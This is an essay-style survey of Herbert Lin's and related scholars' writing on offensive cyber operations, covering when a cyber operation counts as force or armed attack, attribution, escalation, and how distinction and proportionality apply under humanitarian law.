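# Herbert Lin on offensive cyber operations, the use of force and humanitarian law

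## Lin's legal writing and the concepts it rests on

Herbert Lin is an American physicist and scholar of cyber policy. Much of his writing concerns a gap in international law. The UN Charter of 1945 sets out when states may use force, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 are the core treaties on conduct in war. Neither mentions computers, which governments now use to spy on each other and to break each other's machinery. Lin has asked when a cyber operation counts as force, how the rules protecting civilians apply to it, and whether a private company may strike back at an intruder.

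Lin came to these questions from science and government rather than from law. According to his profile at Lawfare, a website on national-security law, he has a doctorate in physics from MIT and worked from 1986 to 1990 on the staff of the US House Armed Services Committee, where he covered defence policy and arms control. From 1990 through 2014 he directed studies at the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, and he became chief scientist of its computing board. As of July 2024 the profile listed him at Stanford University as a senior research scholar at the Center for International Security and Cooperation and a fellow of the Hoover Institution.

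### One committee report and two articles

Lin's legal argument appears in three texts that overlap heavily. The earliest and longest is *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics Regarding U.S. Acquisition and Use of Cyberattack Capabilities*, which William Owens, Kenneth Dam and Lin edited for the National Research Council in 2009. A committee of fourteen, chaired by Owens and Dam, wrote the report. Its members included computer scientists such as David Clark of MIT and lawyers such as Jack Goldsmith of Harvard. Lin was the study director, a staff post, and not a committee member, so the report's findings are the committee's, even where Lin later repeats them as his own.

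The committee's task included proposing suitable definitions of "force" and "armed attack" for operations against computers. The committee worked without classified information, reasoning that the real secrets (specific targets, specific flaws and agents in place) had little bearing on a general framework. As the committee warned, every reference to American capabilities in the report's technical chapter is therefore hypothetical.

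Lin published "Offensive Cyber Operations and the Use of Force" under his own name in 2010. It opens by repeating, nearly word for word, the committee's definition of a cyber attack and its two illustrations. In *Cyber conflict and international humanitarian law*, published in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Lin (2012) acknowledged in his first footnote that the content came mainly from the 2009 report. A claim that appears in more than one of these texts therefore gains no independent support from the repetition. The articles do add Lin's personal endorsement. In the 2012 article he also acknowledged that he was a scientist and policy analyst rather than a lawyer, that his analysis generally reflected US perspectives, and that he had few answers to the open questions, which he expected to keep many analysts employed.

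### Attack and exploitation

Lin first distinguishes cyber attack, which harms a computer, from cyber exploitation, which reads the information on it. In the 2010 article, he illustrates an attack with a virus that erases the hard disk of any computer it infects, leaving the machine useless. His example of exploitation is a virus that searches the disk and emails every file containing a credit card number to the hostile party. The computer still works normally, and the best exploitation is one that the user never notices.

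The formal definition of cyber attack covers any deliberate action to "alter, disrupt, deceive, degrade, or destroy" an adversary's systems, networks or data. Examples include flooding a website with junk traffic, quietly changing an army's deployment timetable, and Stuxnet, the malicious program aimed at Iranian nuclear machinery. In *Overview, Findings, and Recommendations*, the opening chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, the committee insisted that the term refers to a method, regardless of the scale of the effect. The scale depends mostly on what the computer controls. Disabling a computer that runs a generator matters because of the effect on the generator, and the committee held that such indirect effects almost always outweigh the damage to the computer itself.

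Attack and exploitation nonetheless both need a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload. *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, the second chapter of the National Academies report, explains these using the example of a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick. Access is a way of reaching the cabinet, which is simple if it is in a Washington office and very hard if it is aboard the International Space Station. The payload is whatever the intruder does once the drawer is open. Destroying or altering the papers would be an attack, while only photographing them would be exploitation.

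An attacker can gain remote access, usually through the Internet, or close access, through someone near the machine or through its supply chain. The electronics of a fighter aircraft are not online, so the attacker would have to tamper with them in person or before delivery. Lin also mentions gaining access through people, by bribing a janitor to plug in a USB drive or blackmailing a programmer into writing faulty code.

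Since only the payload differs, a victim who discovers an intruder may be unable to tell a spy from a saboteur. This is even harder because, as Lin remarks, an operator can update a payload remotely. Software that copies files this month could erase them next month, so even a perfect analysis of the code would show only what it does now. The 2017 *Introduction to the special issue on strategic dimensions of offensive cyber operations*, in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, gives the example of a state that detects an intrusion into its nuclear command system during a crisis and may mistake intelligence gathering for the start of a pre-emptive strike.

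The law distinguishes sharply between cyberattack and cyberexploitation, although the two are technically similar. The National Academies committee noted in 2009 that, within the US government, attack fell under the statutes for the armed forces and exploitation under those for intelligence, with different agencies in charge. International law likewise does not treat espionage as a use of force. But the committee conceded that the difference between the two may lie mainly in the intruder's intent, which the victim cannot see. They are hardest to tell apart before the payload runs, whereas a wiped disk makes it clear that the operation was an attack.

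### Two bodies of law and three meanings of "attack"

*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may resort to force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The Charter's two exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and, under Article 51, self-defence against an armed attack.

International humanitarian law, or *jus in bello*, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists, whoever began it. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and customary law. Lin picks out three of its principles: military necessity, distinction (attacks may be directed only at military objectives) and proportionality (civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military gain). This body of law is independent of the UN Charter's rules on resorting to force, so a state acting in lawful self-defence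 can still commit war crimes. The 2009 report tends to use "law of armed conflict" for both, while Lin in 2012 used it only for the rules of combat and named the Charter separately.

The word "attack" has a different meaning in each setting. In Lin's technical sense, it covers any deliberate interference with a computer, however trivial. In Article 51 of the UN Charter, an "armed attack" is the grave event that entitles a state to respond with force. *Cyberwarfare and International Law*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats "force" and "armed attack" as separate questions, so an operation might break the Charter's ban on force without giving the victim a right to respond with force. In humanitarian law, under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is any act of "violence against the adversary", and defensive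 acts count as well as offensive ones.

The word "attack" has different meanings in Lin's writing, the UN Charter and humanitarian law. If a foreign agency wipes one firm's payroll records in peacetime, Lin would call that a cyber attack, but hardly anyone would call it an armed attack, and humanitarian law does not apply because there is no armed conflict. If a country under invasion bombs the invader's artillery, the bombing is an attack in humanitarian law and must respect distinction and proportionality, even though under the Charter it is a lawful response to the invader's armed attack. A reader who confuses these meanings could conclude that all malicious software justifies war, or that a defender's bombing is exempt from humanitarian law. The National Research Council's *At the Nexus of Cybersecurity and Public Policy* (2014), which Lin co-edited, cautions that readers must rely on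 context to know what a writer means by such terms.

### How cyber conflict differs from physical conflict

Lin holds that the principles behind both bodies of law remain valid, but he considers their application to any particular cyber operation "at best uncertain" because the laws' drafters had in mind organised armed forces using physical weapons. He calls this traditional kinetic conflict and lists five ways in which cyber conflict differs from it.

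| | Traditional kinetic conflict | Cyber conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | Much of the action at sea and in the air takes place away from civilians | Civilians are everywhere in the same space |
| Offence and defence | Often in rough balance | Offence has the advantage, at least before open hostilities |
| Attribution | Observers presume that governments control the forces | No such presumption holds |
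| Non-state actors | Small numbers limit what they can do | Technology lets them produce some effects on the scale of a large power |
| Distance and borders | Both matter greatly | Distance hardly matters, and intruders cross borders unnoticed |

Each difference calls a legal assumption into question. Distinction is harder to respect when soldiers and civilians share the same cables. The Charter's rules apply to states, but a criminal gang may now do damage that once took an army. In its own comparison, the National Academies committee adds that a cyber attack usually requires more intelligence about the target than a physical one and has less predictable results, which matters to a commander who must estimate civilian harm in advance. One advantage of cyber weapons in that comparison is that their direct effects can often be reversed quickly, whereas a bombed building has to be rebuilt.

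The second row needs qualifying. Lin argues that offence has the advantage because the attacker has to succeed only once and the defender every time. That is persuasive for an attacker who will settle for any victim, but weaker for a military planner who needs a particular computer to fail on a particular night. The committee itself pointed out that an administrator can close an access point with a few keystrokes and without notice, and that a weapon may work only once or a few times before defenders repair the flaw it exploits.

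### Attribution

In that list, Lin calls definitive attribution of a cyber operation to a government "very difficult or impossible". He retracts much of this claim on the next page, in a fuller and better account.

Lin begins by asking what a "perpetrator" is. The word might refer to the machine directly connected to the target, which may belong to an innocent person, the machine that launched the operation, or that machine's location. It might also mean the person at the keyboard, the nation with jurisdiction over that person, or the entity that person was working for. In Lin's example, a person in France controls a machine in Russia at the behest of the Iranian government. Russia, France and Iran are then all defensible answers to "Which country did it?", and a victim who traces the operation only as far as the machine will blame Russia.

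The committee had shown that technical evidence may reveal little about who is responsible for a cyber operation. In the committee's example, hostile traffic reaches US government computers from "Zendia", an invented adversary. Zendia's leaders may have ordered the operation, or junior officials may have acted without approval. Patriotic amateurs may have carried it out while the government ignored them. A criminal group may have done it at the government's request, or outsiders may have hijacked Zendian machines. Zendia's legal position would differ across these cases, even though the traffic could look the same.

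Besides technical evidence, however, investigators can draw on informants, intercepted conversations, resemblance to earlier operations, and knowledge of who had a motive. Lin argues that attribution is impossible only if the perpetrator makes no mistakes, uses techniques that nobody has seen before, leaves no clues, never discusses the operation where others might hear, and acts when no motive is publicly known. He accepts that all of these conditions sometimes hold. But a single lapse may be enough for a useful judgement, and a well-placed informant can identify the government behind an operation even if nobody finds the machine that launched it. The National Academies committee had also concluded in 2009 that the case for attribution "is not as hopeless as it is often portrayed".

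Lin later simplified the scheme in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), reducing the meanings of "perpetrator" to three: a machine, a human intruder, and the party ultimately responsible. His worked example is a 2013 report by the security firm Mandiant on a hacking group it called APT1. Mandiant traced much of the traffic to blocks of Shanghai Internet addresses and found keyboards set to simplified Chinese. It then matched the group's targets, skills and location to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. It was highly confident of the link to the unit but far less confident of the individuals' real names, so investigators can evidently identify the organisation without first identifying the person.

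Better forensics cannot settle what makes a state responsible for hacking. When a warship fires a missile, other governments hold its flag state responsible unless that state can show that the captain acted without authority. No comparable convention covers hackers. Lin borrows a scale from the cyber-policy scholar Jason Healey, on which a state may prohibit hacking but be unable to stop it, or may tolerate, encourage, direct or conduct it. The choice of where responsibility begins on that scale is legal and political, and Lin observes that technology has very little to contribute to it.

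Attribution practice has advanced considerably since 2012, when Lin wrote that no conclusive public proof tied any nation's political leaders to the best-known cyber operations of the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, calls attribution "difficult, but not impossible" and describes an established routine in which investigators study the intruder's methods, software and infrastructure, weigh rival explanations, and assign a level of confidence. High confidence means belief beyond a reasonable doubt with no viable alternative; moderate confidence means clear and convincing evidence that still leaves alternatives open; low confidence means the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps. The briefing lists campaigns between 2012 and 2025 that the US government has publicly attributed to actors working for foreign states,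 but omits accusations that officials made without releasing supporting information.

The catalogue is good evidence against the old claim that attribution is impossible, but it does not show how often attribution fails, because it excludes unsolved cases. Its entries also do not all carry equal weight. The Congressional Research Service ranks a court's finding of guilt above an indictment, and an indictment above an official's statement. Lin notes that early judgements, which rest on less information, are generally less believable than later ones. A government deciding whether to use force in self-defence may have only early judgements to go on.

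## When a cyber operation counts as force or armed attack

A government that has worked out who was behind a cyber operation must still decide whether it was a use of force, an armed attack or neither. The UN Charter does not define either term. Lin observes that lawyers have to infer the meanings from what states, the United Nations and international courts have said in particular cases. In 2012 he thought it unclear whether any court would ever hear a case about a cyber attack. The classification affects whether the victim's police or armed forces take charge and what they may do in response. It also determines how far an attacker can go before the victim gains a legal right to use force.

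### The effects-based argument

*Legal and Ethical Perspectives on Cyberattack*, the seventh chapter of the 2009 committee's National Academies report, starts from the premise that whether a cyber attack is a use of force depends on its effects, whatever the means. On this view, a cyber attack is not a milder form of warfare merely because its target is a computer. The committee took its easy cases from the lawyer Michael Schmitt. Disabling an air traffic control system so that a plane crashes and many people die is a use of force, but disrupting military research by attacking one university's network is not.

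Lawyers have traditionally looked for death, injury or destroyed property when deciding whether an act counts as force. The committee reasoned that modern societies also depend on infrastructure that computers increasingly control, so significant interference with it "can reasonably be regarded" as force even without physical damage. It concluded that a cyber attack with a significant impact on how a nation's infrastructure works would be an armed attack under Article 51.

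The premises don't fully support that conclusion. If only effects matter, a virus that does what a bomb does should have the same legal status as the bomb. But bombs always cause physical damage, so states have had little occasion to decide how to classify one that only cut off the power. The committee imagined a physical attack that "somehow managed" to do this and assumed it would be an armed attack. It also moved from "can reasonably be regarded" as force to "would be" an armed attack, although it presumed that an armed attack must be larger in scale than a mere use of force. It then asked how long an outage must last to qualify, but did not answer. Its claim about infrastructure is therefore best read as a proposal for how the law should develop.

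Lin was more cautious when he wrote under his own name three years later. He imagined a series of cyber attacks on an adversary's financial institutions that causes heavy losses, panic in the streets and a loss of confidence in the government, but directly kills nobody and causes no physical damage. He asked on what basis this would be force rather than a kind of economic or political sanction. "One possible answer", he wrote, is that a cyber attack is an armed attack if it has the same effects as a physical attack that would qualify. He did not repeat the committee's claim about infrastructure. Without that claim, his answer does not settle his own example, because applying it requires identifying a physical attack that causes panic and losses but no damage.

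### Three ways to attack a stock exchange

The National Academies committee had worked through a similar problem using a stock exchange in its imaginary Zendia. If someone bombed the exchange at night, when few people were inside, and trading resumed at a backup site within hours, the committee thought most observers would call it a use of force or an armed attack. A cyber attack that stopped trading for the same few hours could do the same economic harm, but the committee considered it less likely to count because it leaves the building standing. This is consistent with judging an operation by its effects, but the deciding effect is the damage to the building rather than the interruption to trading.

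If the attacker kept repeating the operation and trading stopped for days or weeks, the committee concludes instead that this would "surely" be a use of force, or even an armed attack, though no buildings were damaged. This conclusion rests on the infrastructure premise, under which the interruption alone is enough. The committee gives no separate argument for it and does not say how long trading would have to stop.

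The attacker might instead corrupt the data that traders use. Trading would continue on false information, and the market might collapse only when somebody discovered the problem. To show how far small errors can accumulate, the committee cited an accident at the Vancouver stock exchange, which introduced an index in 1982. After 22 months of rounding errors, the index stood at 524.881 instead of the correct 1009.811.

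The Vancouver case shows that a large error can build up in small steps. It is weaker evidence about economic harm, because the error was in a published index and not in share prices. But it does expose a difficulty for any test based on effects, because the damage would not have looked like an attack on any particular day. The committee left open how much loss, chaos or lost confidence would make slow corruption a use of force. It raised the same question about a factory whose products contain hidden flaws that lead, many months later, to breakdowns, insurance losses and a few deaths.

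### Sanctions, blockades and the problem of means

The most serious objection to the effects-based test comes from Lin's own observation that the Charter is "in some ways internally inconsistent". Article 2(4) bans force that could harm people or property, while Article 41 lets the Security Council impose economic sanctions that could also harm them. If two measures can do equal harm and only one is force, then whether a measure counts as force must depend at least partly on the means used.

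The National Academies committee had drawn the contrast more sharply by comparing sanctions with a blockade. Sanctions do not appear to count as force, even when they cause as much death and destruction as a military attack that would count, though the target state often disputes this. A blockade with similar results does count. The committee offered two explanations. First, states that impose sanctions are declining trade they were never obliged to conduct, whereas a blockade stops everyone's trade, including that of unwilling third parties. Second, effective sanctions generally need many states to cooperate, whereas one state can mount a blockade. The second explanation is weak, since the committee itself observed that the United States could cripple a foreign weapons system by refusing to sell spare parts for it.

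The difference between withholding one's own trade and obstructing other people's is more useful. Hacking a stock exchange obstructs other people's business, so a prolonged outage looks more like a blockade than like sanctions. A defender of the effects-based test could then say that effects determine which acts of obstruction count as force, and that refusals to trade never count, whatever harm they do. This would preserve much of the test, but the defender would have to concede that the way a state causes harm is legally relevant.

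The wording of Article 41 creates a further problem for the committee. The article lists interrupting a country's rail, postal, telegraphic, radio and "other means of communication" among the measures "not involving the use of armed force". Schmitt, in *Cyber Operations in International Law* (2010), reads this as necessarily including cyber communications. The Security Council could therefore order a country's disconnection from the Internet as a measure short of armed force. Yet on the committee's account, a state that disabled the same network on its own might be committing an armed attack. The Council's approval would make the act lawful, but it is hard to see how it could change whether the act was armed. Schmitt notes that Article 2(4) says "force" and not "armed force", so a disconnection might still be unarmed force under that article. This doesn't resolve the problem under Article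 51, which requires an armed attack.

In *Cyber-Attacks and the Use of Force*, Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman (2010) imagines that the United States wants to undermine Iran's banks and could do so in four ways, all with roughly the same impact on the economy and the population. He then applies three readings of "force" that states and scholars have proposed since 1945.

| Option | Force as armed violence | Force as coercion | Force as interference in another state's domain |
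|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes on banking facilities | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Cutting the banks off from the US financial system | No | Arguably | Probably not |
| Secretly flooding Iran with counterfeit currency | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Scrambling the banks' data | No | Arguably | Yes |

A test based only on effects would have to treat all four options alike, and only the coercion reading comes close to doing so. Developing states, often with Soviet support, argued for this reading during the Cold War, while the United States and its allies resisted it. As Schmitt recounts, the Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to extend Article 2(4) to economic coercion, and states preparing a UN declaration in 1970 again declined to include economic and political pressure. The interference reading gives the result that the committee wanted for cyber attacks, but it also makes counterfeiting a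 use of force. Waxman reports that efforts to include propaganda or political subversion on similar grounds never gained much support.

Waxman sees the appeal of the infrastructure premise. If only violent consequences count, blowing up a power system through its control computers may be force while shutting it down for months is not, even though the shutdown could do more harm. But he warns that treating every attack on critical infrastructure as force would fail to distinguish hacking from other economic and political interference that does as much harm. The committee's version is narrower because it requires a "significant impact", but it still doesn't make that distinction, since sanctions can have a significant impact too.

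### Schmitt's seven criteria

Schmitt's solution considers an operation's means as well as its effects. He lists seven factors that he expects states to weigh when they decide whether an operation was force: the severity of the harm, how soon it appears, how directly it follows from the act, how invasive the operation is, how easily observers can measure the results, whether international law presumes that kind of conduct legitimate, and how closely a state is involved. Severity matters most, and physical harm to people or property is enough by itself if it goes beyond minor inconvenience. The hidden factory flaws would therefore probably qualify as force once people died, however long that took.

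The criteria explain why sanctions are not force. Sanctions may cause great suffering, but they do so through markets and other people's decisions, the suffering is hard to quantify, imposing them requires no intrusion, and states presume economic pressure to be legitimate. Some of these factors concern effects, but invasiveness and presumed legitimacy concern what the state did, so Schmitt's scheme is a compromise between judging by effects and judging by means.

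Schmitt applied this test to the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia, which came mostly from Russia and disrupted government, banking and the news media after the authorities moved a Soviet war memorial. Nobody died and nothing physical was damaged. But the consequences were severe, immediate and direct, and the attackers had penetrated systems designed to be secure. The difficulty of quantifying the harm weighed against classifying the attacks as force. Schmitt concluded that, taken together, they "arguably reached the use of force threshold", and that other states should have treated them as force if Russia had been legally responsible.

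This result supports, though not strongly, the committee's belief that disruption without damage can be force. Schmitt does not weight the factors, and he admits that they leave states "significant latitude", so another lawyer could apply the same list to Estonia and reach the opposite conclusion. He also says that a psychological operation meant only to undermine confidence in an economy is not force. Lin's hypothetical attack on financial institutions also undermines that confidence, and whether it is force may depend on whether one describes it as sabotage or as pressure.

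### What governments have said

American officials adopted part of the effects-based test. In a 1999 assessment quoted by Waxman, the Defense Department expected the international community to be more interested in the consequences of a computer attack "than in its mechanism". In 2010 General Keith Alexander, the nominee to lead US Cyber Command, told the Senate that states had no agreed definition of force "in or out of cyberspace" and might apply different thresholds. In September 2012 the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, publicly stated its position that cyber activities causing "death, injury, or significant destruction" would probably count as force, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). His examples included triggering a meltdown at a nuclear plant and opening a dam to cause a flood.

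Koh's examples all involve physical harm. They support the equivalence between cyber and physical attacks that Lin called one possible answer, but they don't address the committee's claim about infrastructure. A group of experts convened by a NATO centre published the first Tallinn Manual in 2013. It contains 95 rules on cyber conflict, but it is an academic text and doesn't bind any government.

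The United States also has an unusual view of the gap between force and armed attack. Waxman explains that it has historically combined a narrow view of which acts are force with a permissive view of how severe an attack must be to justify self-defence. If that approach carries over to cyber operations, reclassifying one as force may both prohibit it and entitle the victim to respond with force.

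Spying on foreign networks and preparing to disable them do not have the consequences of a bombing, so the effects-based test does not cover them. Waxman suspects that this is part of the test's appeal to the US government, whose agencies are very good at both.

### Software that can spy and destroy

Nearly every country's domestic law makes espionage a crime, but international law does not prohibit it. The National Academies committee quoted the military lawyer W. Hays Parks, who attributed this to states tacitly acknowledging that they all spy and consider it important. If that is right, a state may enter a foreign computer to steal information, and even disable its security software to install a program that records keystrokes.

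The exception is less secure when the spy's equipment could also be used as a weapon. States have sometimes treated intelligence-gathering by ships, submarines and aircraft as a military threat, and the committee noted that such craft could, in principle, open fire. It then described software that could also both spy and attack. One part of the program copies traffic and sends it back to the program's owner. The other part, when instructed, destroys the memory that the computer needs to start up. In a variation, the program arrives without a destructive part and its owner adds one later.

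Planted software does no damage until someone instructs it to act, so the effects-based test gives little reason to call it a use of force before then. It might be a threat of force, which Article 2(4) also forbids. But the committee observed that the threatened party must know about a threat, and such software is meant to stay hidden. Schmitt is stricter and considers planted software a threat only if the target knows about it and the state that planted it exploits that knowledge to coerce the target.

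The remaining possibility is that the program amounts to an imminent attack, which would justify self-defence before any damage occurs. The committee compared it with a tunnel that Zendia has dug beneath a neighbour's military base. The neighbour may well regard the tunnel as hostile, but Zendia's having the means to attack is not enough to justify striking first. Outside observers are more likely to accept a first strike if the adversary could do serious harm without warning and has shown hostile intent in other ways. Planted software can easily act without warning, but intent is harder to establish, and Waxman adds that even a victim who is sure of the intent may have no idea when the attack will come.

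The most defensible reading of these arguments is that dual-purpose software, by itself, is espionage. It becomes a threat if its owner uses it for blackmail, and evidence of an imminent attack if there are other signs that the owner means to activate it. This reading protects governments from going to war over ordinary spying, but it may also bar a victim from responding with force to the most dangerous software it finds. The victim can still remove the software.

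### Responding below the threshold

In 2012 Lin judged that nearly all known hostile cyber operations, against any country, had fallen short of "any plausible threshold" for force or armed attack. He concluded that policymakers' most pressing problem was how to respond to these lesser operations. Hathaway and colleagues (2012) similarly found in *The Law of Cyber-Attack* that the law of war offers a useful framework for only a "very small slice" of cyber attacks. Two cases may be exceptions. Physical destruction of the kind that Stuxnet was allegedly built to cause would be force under Schmitt's severity criterion, and the Estonia case is arguable. The general pattern is still theft, vandalism and disruption that leaves no physical trace.

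A state that suffers such an operation can respond with what the National Academies committee called self-help, meaning any response that neither amounts to force nor breaks a treaty. One example is collecting information about the attacking computer without damaging it. The committee also thought that a state could probably carry out a small operation to stop an attack in progress on a single system, much as border guards may shoot at armed intruders.

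Schmitt gives a more detailed account. A state may always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats or blocking traffic from the offending country. It may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal but become permissible as a reply to another state's illegal act. The conditions are strict:

- The original wrong must still be going on, because the purpose is to end it and not to punish.
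- The victim must first call on the other state to stop.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury.
- Only the injured state may act, and it may not use force.

A state whose networks are failing may not have time for formal demands, and Schmitt concedes that these limits make countermeasures less useful in an emergency. The ban on force also somewhat weakens the committee's comparison with border guards, who do use force. The comparison works only if disabling one hostile machine is too slight to count as force. Bruno Simma, a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued in a separate opinion of 2003 that a state may use limited military force against an unlawful use of force that falls short of an armed attack. Schmitt objects that this contradicts the Charter's text, but acknowledges that if states accepted it, they could answer cyber force with cyber force.

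The United States has since adopted a more active policy called "defend forward". The Hoover Institution's *“Defend Forward” and Sovereignty* describes its aim as disrupting malicious cyber activity at its source, including activity "below the level of armed conflict". The policy addresses the operations that Lin thought most pressing. It also appears to involve American operations on computers in other countries, so staying below the threshold of force does not remove every legal objection.

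### Escalation and ending a cyber conflict

Responding to small attacks may deter them, but it may also lead to a larger conflict. The 2009 committee considered two possible regimes and did not choose between them. States might recognise a class of hostile acts that fall short of force but entitle the victim to hit back at once, so that attackers could not count on going unpunished. Or, if their priority was to avoid escalation, states might require the victim to absorb the initial damage and respond only afterwards.

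Lin took up the problem in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012), an article that draws largely on another chapter of the 2009 report. He distinguishes four ways in which a conflict can grow. A government may escalate deliberately. It may also escalate inadvertently, by taking a step that it considers mild but its opponent considers grave, or accidentally, when a weapon hits the wrong target. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes two others into fighting, perhaps by attacking both and making each blame the other.

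Planted software makes misunderstanding more likely. Lin suggests that during a crisis, a country would scan its important networks more thoroughly than usual and might find hostile programs planted long before and mistake them for signs of an impending attack. The two governments may also disagree about when the hostile act began, since the country that planted the program may think nothing has happened until the program is activated. A carefully limited attack is also an unreliable way to send a message, because the target may not pick it out from the daily intrusions by criminals and teenagers.

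Lin considered whether governments could agree to put some targets off limits, such as the main power grid or the banking system. Banks are constantly under attack, so the agreement would have to cover only serious damage. Attackers would also need a way to recognise protected computers, but a digital label on each one would show every other enemy which computers to target.

Lin is equally doubtful about cease-fires. Satellite images can show an army withdrawing, but no comparable evidence shows that a cyber force has stood down. If one side breaks into the other's networks to check, the other may think the attacks have resumed. Patriotic hackers may ignore the agreement, and criminals are not party to it. A serious cease-fire might also require each side to disarm the software it had planted, which he compares to clearing mines. To do that, a state would need a record of where its programs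 were or a way to contact them, which may rule out weapons that operate entirely on their own. It would also have to decide how much to tell a recent enemy about the weaknesses it had found.

Later research is somewhat reassuring. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* reports that digital conflict typically does not lead to escalation between states. In survey experiments, participants who chose a cyber option in response to a militarised crisis did so more often than not to calm the situation. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that optimists and pessimists are each partly right, and that the danger varies with the setting, from relative peace to impending war.

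These findings count against any general claim that cyber conflict tends to spiral. Lin made the narrower claim that escalation could happen in certain ways, especially in a crisis between states already close to fighting. A record of mostly minor peacetime operations provides little evidence about such escalation, and survey respondents know that the crisis they are asked about is imaginary. The research does suggest that governments can answer most sub-threshold operations without much risk of war, which makes Lin's warnings more relevant to crisis planning than to everyday policy.

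## How distinction and proportionality apply to cyber operations

Lin considers the principles of humanitarian law valid for cyber operations, but how to apply them is uncertain, partly because commanders have little experience with it. The National Academies committee said that legal review of a conventional strike tends to go smoothly because commanders and their lawyers already share a sense of what the law allows, but few had that sense for cyber operations. James Miller, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that legal review of cyber operations in the Kosovo conflict had been very challenging because the effects might spread and each decision would set a precedent.

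### Telling a military computer from a civilian one

Distinction depends on what counts as a military objective. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. Lin adds that a merely political or economic advantage is not enough.

A gunner can recognise a tank by sight and reasonably presume that one behind enemy lines belongs to the enemy, but a computer has no comparable signs of what it is or whose it is. In one of the committee's examples, an informant supplies the network address of a computer that controls Zendia's air defences, but not its location. The committee did not decide whether the attacker must locate the computer before striking it. It also asked whether a state that does not label its computers as military or civilian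 could object when an attacker destroys a civilian one. Article 52 suggests that the state could, because attackers must presume that objects normally devoted to civilian purposes are civilian.

Even when an attacker knows exactly what a computer does, both soldiers and civilians may depend on it. Lin notes that much US military communication travels over privately owned networks and that military bases draw power from the civilian grid. Under many interpretations of the law, this military use makes the networks and the grid lawful targets. The treaties do not expressly address such dual-use objects, but Lin cites a Red Cross commentary suggesting that states may attack them if the attack is also proportionate.

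In *Get off my cloud*, Droege (2012), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writing in a personal capacity, reported the prevailing view that even marginal military use makes the whole object a military objective, except for any separable civilian parts. On this view, a server on which 5 per cent of the data is military would be a lawful target for bombs as well as malware. Messages can also take many routes, and the experts behind the Tallinn Manual concluded that if nobody can tell which part of a network will carry military traffic, the entire network is a military objective. Droege inferred that distinction would probably do little to protect civilian infrastructure in cyberspace and that most of the protection would have to come from proportionality.

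The requirement of a definite military advantage limits this somewhat, because cutting one cable may achieve nothing if messages can take another route. Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020) argue in *Twenty years on* that cyber weapons are not inherently indiscriminate, because operators inside a system know where they are, and programmers can write even self-spreading software so that it damages only specific equipment. This addresses the fear that attackers cannot control what they hit, but not Droege's worry that the law lets them target too much.

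Lin also cites the rule that a defending state must protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, for example by keeping military targets away from densely populated areas. The digital equivalent would be to keep military and civilian systems apart, but the committee found it unclear when the law requires this. Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, recommends that states take feasible steps in peacetime, such as separating military components from purely civilian ones. A state could reasonably keep military data on separate servers, but few could build a second national power grid for military use. The committee held that an attacker must still judge proportionality even when the enemy deliberately mixes military and civilian assets.

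### Shutting down a power grid

In war, proportionality compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with the military advantage expected from that same attack. People often think it limits a victim to inflicting about as much harm as it suffered, which the committee called a misperception. The mistake is understandable because peacetime countermeasures do have to be proportionate to the injury. A state that has lost one radar station may destroy ten in reply if the danger to civilians is small, but even losing thousands of civilians would not give it the right to kill civilians for a trivial military gain.

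Lin points out that a commander who wants to shut down a grid supplying both an enemy's war effort and its homes first needs adequate intelligence about the power plant and what depends on it. For example, the commander's judgement should depend on whether a hospital has working generators. The committee warned that such information is hard to obtain, especially at short notice.

Indirect harm counts if the commander can reasonably foresee it. In the committee's example, a cyber attack disables a telephone exchange for several hours. If the exchange serves a hospital and patients may die because of the interruption, the commander must include those deaths in the calculation. Gisel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to intensive-care patients who die when an operation against the grid cuts off their hospital's electricity.

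Commanders may disregard outcomes they know to be very unlikely. But the committee insisted that they may not ignore a risk merely because they can't measure it, since that would give it zero weight. If a shutdown had a one-in-five chance of killing twenty patients, the expected toll would be four deaths. The decision is harder when the commander can't tell whether the chance is one in five or one in five hundred, and the committee had no formula for this. A cautious commander could gather more intelligence, choose a narrower operation or wait, though each has military disadvantages.

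Many cyber attacks are reversible, which can help them meet the test of proportionality. If bombs destroy a grid's control centres, civilians may lack power long after the war, whereas engineers may be able to restore a grid quickly after a cyber attack. The attacker gets the same military benefit if it can repeat the shutdown as needed. The committee therefore thought that a cyber attack might be proportionate where bombing was not. It added that a commander may even be obliged to choose a cyber weapon with a somewhat smaller military effect if it would do substantially less harm to civilians.

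This argument applies to damage to the grid but not to lasting harm to the people who depend on it, such as a patient who dies during the outage. Reversibility also does not make a civilian object a lawful target. Droege reports that some commentators have argued otherwise, and rejects their view because attackers may aim only at military objectives.

### Lost function and lost data

The committee and Lin applied proportionality to the grid without first settling whether a shutdown that breaks nothing is an "attack" under humanitarian law. Most of the detailed rules on distinction and proportionality restrict only attacks. If a shutdown isn't an attack because it is reversible, those rules may not apply to it, and the ban on attacking civilian objects may not protect even a purely civilian grid.

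Gisel and colleagues set out the positions that states and experts had taken by 2020. The table applies them to a hypothetical case in which malware shuts down a grid for two days, until engineers reinstall the operating system on its control computers. No deaths, injuries or physical damage are foreseeable in this case.

| Position | Is the shutdown an attack? |
|---|---|
| Denmark | No, because there is no physical damage |
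| United States | Probably not, because temporary or reversible effects count against it |
| Majority of the Tallinn Manual's experts | No, because engineers did not have to replace physical components |
| Some of the other Tallinn experts | Yes, because engineers had to reinstall the operating system |
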